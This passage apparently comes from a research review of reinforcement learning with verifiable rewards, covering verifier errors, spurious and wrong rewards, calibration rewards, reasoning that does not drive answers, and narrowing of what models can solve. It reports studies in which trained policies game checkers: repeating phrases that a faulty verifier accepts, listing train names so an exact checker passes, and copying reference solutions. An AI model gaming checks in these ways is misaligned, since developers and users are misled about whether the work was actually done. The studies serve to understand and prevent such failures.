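"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer and disappeared during training. The two phrases associated with correct arithmetic became more common and stopped further progress, because a rollout that contained one earned the full reward even if its answer was wrong.

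A verifier's initial error rate therefore predicts the outcome of training poorly. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right value, they halved the range of wrongly accepted answers, yet the policies ended up worse than when it accepted them on both sides. The outcome also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it wasn't harmed by a verifier that accepted "python" as an answer. And when the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the policies didn't exploit it.

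These errors are artificial and the task is simple, but trained policies have exploited real model judges in much the same way, by giving empty or meaningless answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

### Can a policy learn from random or wrong rewards?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that random rewards can improve a model, even though they have J = 0 and so shouldn't improve a policy systematically. They raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Wrong reference answers also produced large gains. But the same rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

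Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 can then rise only to 0.12. A token at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit, which would be above 1, but the lower limit still prevents large falls. Random updates can therefore strengthen habits that are already common. Qwen2.5-Math already had a habit of reasoning by writing code without running it, which helps it with maths. The share of its answers that do this rose from 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards.

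Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers in Qwen models that switch from reasoning to recalling memorized answers after this kind of training. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and finds the clipping effect too small to explain them. It suggests that a more accurate model benefits because fewer of its rollouts are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

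In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how the base model affects the gains from training on random rewards. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from soon after the switch to more selected, task-focused data. They trained both on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of rollouts. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which checkpoint had written the rollouts, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9.

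Mao and colleagues conclude that the later checkpoint already had abilities it wasn't fully using, and that training could bring them out even when the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. The problems were synthetic, so memorized answers can't explain the whole effect. Both checkpoints also trained on the same rollouts, so the difference between them can't come from the rollouts' accuracy. The gains were unreliable, though. The later checkpoint's best run took it from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain for that set of rollouts was only 4.5 points, so most runs achieved little.

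The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to a third checkpoint, from slightly further into the task-focused stage, and replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, but accuracy never rose above 23% when the prompt was only random tokens.

Some of the reported gains may also depend on how researchers measured the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. If a paper's prompt makes the starting model look worse than it is, a gain that comes only from learning the expected format will look like better reasoning.

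### Wrong references

Zhu and Kang reexamined the claim that wrong reference answers work nearly as well as right ones. They used the same dataset as Shao and colleagues, who had collected Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mistakes as references. They removed the 16.4% of references that were or might be right, then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

By their account, Shao's model had come within 5 points on MATH-500 of a model trained on correct references. With the correct answers removed, the gap was 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. The policy still did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it solved fewer problems. It also did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The apparent gain from wrong references was therefore probably in formatting or consistency.

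A wrong reference affects J differently from a random flip. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly in 40% of its rollouts and gives one particular wrong answer in 20%. If that wrong answer is the reference, the verifier rejects every correct rollout and accepts a third of the incorrect ones, so J = 1 − 0.33 − 1 = −0.33 for this question. A dataset with 10% wrong references trains the policy in the right direction on most questions and in the wrong direction on some of those with wrong references. Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

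The model's own mistakes are especially easy to reinforce because it already tends to make them. Using them as references produced average rewards 149% higher than using correct references. Using random integers as references hurt accuracy even more, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it was before training. Correct reasoning almost never leads to a random integer, so the few rewarded answers matched by chance.

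### Randomly flipped rewards

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied a milder kind of noise. It flipped the rewards for a share of the questions, so that incorrect answers earned the reward and correct ones earned nothing. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions flipped, and to 75.9% with none flipped. With 50% flipped, where J is 0, the model learned nothing.

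The comparison between 72.0% and 75.9% is useful evidence, but the rise from 4.8% is misleading. The same base model averaged 41.0% across six maths benchmarks in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so most of the early gain probably came from better formatting. Zhu and Kang also object that rule-based verifiers don't flip verdicts at random in practice.

Tolerance for noise varies between models and depends on how the errors are distributed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

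There is good evidence that random rewards can raise some models' scores and that Qwen models can learn despite a good deal of random noise. Zhu and Kang's check contradicts the claim that wrong references are nearly as good as right ones. It is less clear how far these findings extend beyond Qwen, because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains from random rewards an open question.

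### Errors in real datasets

Zhu and Kang also measured how much people's accidental errors harm training. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each with a reference query in the database language SQL. The verifier runs the policy's query and the reference query and checks whether the results match. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 training examples. One of them proposed corrections and the other checked them, and they corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

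They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when the models were trained on the originals. They tested the models on BIRD questions that another organization had corrected, so the test didn't simply reward agreement with their own corrections. They trained on only 600 examples, with ten passes through them, so the size of the loss may not be the same for larger datasets. Still, the result is direct evidence that ordinary mistakes in references can substantially harm training.

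Incomplete tests did almost no measurable harm in an experiment from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). MBPP, a set of short Python problems, comes with about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. Another project generated about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others.

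The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, they were only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Two models from other families had similar patterns of wrongly rewarded programs.

These policies received rewards for some wrong programs but did not learn to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about the same at the start and end of training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang found no sign of tricks such as code written to recognize the tests. If a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both earn the same reward, so training does not favor the wrong one. Every passing program failed the extra tests in only 12% of the groups that had a passing program.

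However, the experiment couldn't have shown a large loss, because training improved accuracy on new MBPP problems by less than 3 points with either set of tests. Zhang warns that larger models or longer training might behave differently.

### Remedies

If developers know the error rates, they can rearrange the formula for the average reward to correct for random errors. The adjusted reward (r − a) / J averages exactly r*. But GRPO's normalization cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so developers have to apply the correction after normalizing. Dividing by J also increases the variance, by a factor of four at J = 0.5. Egashira and colleagues say that one published correction in effect changes the learning rate.

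Such methods do help in some settings. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often a reward model gives the wrong verdict and corrects for it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this improved maths accuracy by up to 6.7 points. They cite another method that gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward.

The corrections fail when the references are wrong. Zhu and Kang tested five improved algorithms with 50% of the references wrong, and gave one of them the true error rates. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all were 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO trained with correct references. A correction based on a single error rate can't help much when the reward favors correct answers on some questions and wrong answers on others.

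Correcting the references worked, but two people had to check each BIRD example. Gupta and Joshi found no other remedy for wrong references in the studies they reviewed.

For code, developers can find weak tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed extra tests. This count predicted which problems would later give unearned rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of these rewards.

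Stricter tests can introduce new false negatives. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests in the main experiment and confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the rest had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of software repair in which 61.9% of the replacement tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference patch.

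Developers who have an accurate but expensive verifier can also use it for some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly restored the accuracy lost to "Certainly" and to near misses. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required a perfect verifier in every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

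## What can go wrong when the verifier makes no mistake?

Even if every reference is right and every comparison is exact, a match shows only that the rollout ended in the right answer. The policy gets the same reward whether it solved the problem, guessed, or found a way to avoid solving it. Whether rewarding all three is an error depends on what the developers want. As Gupta and Joshi point out, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

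### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

People read a model's written reasoning to check its answers or to look for unwanted behavior. This works only if a reader can follow the reasoning and the answer depends on it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured both properties before and after RLVR.

Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the reasoning off after each token k and compute p_k, the probability that the model gives its eventual answer at that point. With T tokens of reasoning in total,

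CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token on, CIR is 0, because the reasoning didn't change that probability. If the probability stays at 0.1 for half of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.18.

The second measure is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning with missing steps can still pass, so low scores are more informative than high ones.

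The experiments tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can score. For Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell during training on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it started reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

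Many of these tasks apparently don't require written reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned, but where either measure had ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. Low-scoring reasoning therefore did little harm to accuracy, but it would mislead anyone who took it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

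A little supervised fine-tuning before RLVR helped. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples per setting, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without fine-tuning, and SR at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Final accuracy was roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets of examples and 30% with none.

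They also tried adding CIR or SR to the reward, which needs no examples. Rewarding either measure raised it, and generally the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they repeated the test with paraphrases of the question removed, and SR still improved. But an SR reward relies on a language model's verdicts, and policies have learned to exploit such verdicts in longer runs. According to *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), developers seldom reward the reasoning directly because it is hard to do in practice.

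### Right answers from faulty steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers also improves reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In large groups, GRPO's average advantages are

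- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training favors sound reasoning on average.

Suppose 40% of rollouts use sound reasoning (p = 0.4), and sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) while flawed reasoning does so 30% of the time (β = 0.3). Sound reasoning then gets an average advantage of +0.72 and flawed reasoning gets −0.48. But a third of the correct answers come from flawed reasoning, and those rollouts get the same +0.92 as sound rollouts with correct answers. The theorem also uses a single success rate, β, for all flawed reasoning. If one shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time, its average advantage is +0.52, so training makes that shortcut more common.

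Researchers have to read the reasoning to find out how often a correct answer follows from faulty steps. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read solutions to the GSM8K questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the model trained with RLVR to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Both models usually produced a sound solution to even the hardest questions, but these counts don't measure what share of the correct rollouts contained faulty steps.

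### Guessing and calibration

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, "I don't know" always gets 0. A policy with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 by guessing and 0 by abstaining. In a GRPO group of eight rollouts where only one guess is correct, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. The other seven get −0.38 each, whether they answered wrongly or abstained.

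An exact checker doesn't score tone, so hedging doesn't lower the reward for a correct answer. It also doesn't reward the policy for hedging more when it is more likely to be wrong. Some reward models have a different problem with confidence because they score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

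r = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right. With p = 0.3, stating a confidence of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27.

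Some other penalties that encourage honest confidence can favor deliberately wrong answers. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and with p = 0.3 an honest answer would earn −0.31 on average. The policy could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Under the Brier score, that wrong answer also earns 0, but an honest attempt earns p² on average, which is never negative. The policy therefore still has an incentive to guess, but it now also has an incentive to report that it is guessing.

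Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two kinds of question. One kind came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed at least one necessary paragraph from two-thirds of these questions. They report the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

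| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Adding the calibration term lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to the share of questions it got wrong. A model that reported full confidence in every answer would have the same error. Training still lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA, because it answered more questions correctly. On six datasets it hadn't trained on, its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

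The calibration reward lowered that figure to 0.21, which is still a large error, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward, even though the correctness-only model had never practiced stating its confidence. Asking that model to analyze its uncertainty first reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Shortcuts past an exact checker

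A verifier can apply its test perfectly even though the test leaves out part of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applied each rule to the same trains and compared the results with the known directions. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of writing a rule, and the verifier accepted these lists.

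To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colors and other attributes. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They tested each model on 1,000 tasks, 250 of them in the hardest group.

| Model | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on hardest tasks | Shortcuts on all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
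| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 mini found more real rules when it reasoned for longer, but it also took more shortcuts. Eight models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, took none. This comparison is only suggestive, because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer than OLMo-3 32B, did take some.

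A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the stricter checker that renames the trains. When the model was trained with the original checker, its rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the original checker's reward kept rising while the stricter checker's leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the model was trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The shortcut therefore came from the reward, and training with the stricter checker prevented it. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model.

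Coding agents have also obtained the reference solution from their environment, and a copied solution passes even a perfect set of tests.

### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

RLVR makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it reduces the number of problems the model can solve at all. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

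pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 31% to 47.5%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better at k = 1, but their starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved nearly every problem that the trained model did. Six training algorithms gave similar results. They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to find without adding new ones, whereas imitating a stronger model's reasoning does add new ones.

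Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. This is a serious concern for AIME, where 1,024 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and a language model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed ahead of its starting model up to k = 1,024. But luck can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes all its tests. And for most of the hardest maths questions that Yue and colleagues checked, the starting model had produced at least one sound solution.

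In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but explain the fall differently. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH dataset. The table shows its average scores on two other maths benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
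| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 training passes barely raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. If even one of eight rollouts is correct, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256. But it can make the policy's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems.

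Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Luck could account for part of this, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 500 goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from runs in which they updated the policy only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout fails, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which pushes the policy away from its failed attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

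A method based on this gives most of the weight to unsolved problems. It matched or beat the starting model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested, but its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why studies disagree. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then continued with GRPO. Practice on the common digits narrowed what the network could recognize, while practice on the rare ones widened it at first, but later the network forgot the common digits. They report the same trade-off in language models. On unfamiliar tasks, a model has little to forget, so its gains from hard problems show up in pass@k. In maths, where models already solve many problems, forgetting can hide those gains.

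Two other papers are closer to Yue and colleagues' position. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside solutions, such as a stronger model's, RLVR mainly changes how often a policy produces outputs it could already produce. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed models' final outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

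The narrowing is well documented for standard RLVR on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The evidence that RLVR can't teach a model to solve new problems is much weaker, given Chen and colleagues' results from training only on failures. The loss matters most to developers who sample many answers and pick the best, as SWE-RL did with 500 patches per issue. Switching to a reward model may not avoid it, since Chen and colleagues note that training on human feedback also makes a model's outputs less varied.

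### Tasks without a reference

Many requests have no single answer that developers could store as a reference. A letter of condolence can be formal or intimate, and a plan for a week in Rome can leave out the Colosseum and still be excellent. Rewarding a model for resembling one good letter would penalize it for writing a different one that is just as good. People can usually say which of two letters they prefer even if they couldn't describe the ideal one, and a reward model can learn from those choices.

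The same is true of tone and helpfulness. Pan and colleagues consider training on human feedback effective for helpfulness and harmlessness but poorly suited to multi-step reasoning, and they say that rules and reward models often complement each other. Written criteria are another option for open-ended tasks, but Gupta and Joshi warn that both the criteria and the judge's verdicts can be wrong.

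Developers who use both kinds of reward generally choose the scorer according to the type of prompt. DeepSeek-R1's final stage mixed reasoning prompts with general ones, while *Nemotron-Cascade* trains on one type of task at a time. It starts with a reward model for general quality, then moves on to following instructions, maths, programming and software repair. The stages are separate partly to save time, because checking a maths answer is much faster than running a program, and in a mixed batch the fast checks have to wait for the slow ones. Separate stages also allow different settings for each type of task.

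Training with the reward model came first because it made answers less verbose, which also improved the model's reasoning. Later stages rarely reversed earlier gains. Over the whole sequence, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 70.0 to 87.9 on ArenaHard, from 72.8% to 80.1% on the 2025 AIME, and from 56.7% to 71.1% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems.

Other developers train a separate specialist for each domain and then merge them. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek and the teams behind Kimi, GLM-5 and MiMo as examples. These teams train the specialists with reinforcement learning, then use distillation to transfer their abilities to one model, which learns from the specialists' predictions on its own outputs. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a single model on coding, terminal and office tasks together. When they alternated between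 tasks from one batch to the next, the model began to misuse its tools and its reward collapsed, but training was stable when every batch contained all the tasks. They did not include open-ended writing, so it remains unclear whether training would be as stable if some of the rewards came from a reward model.
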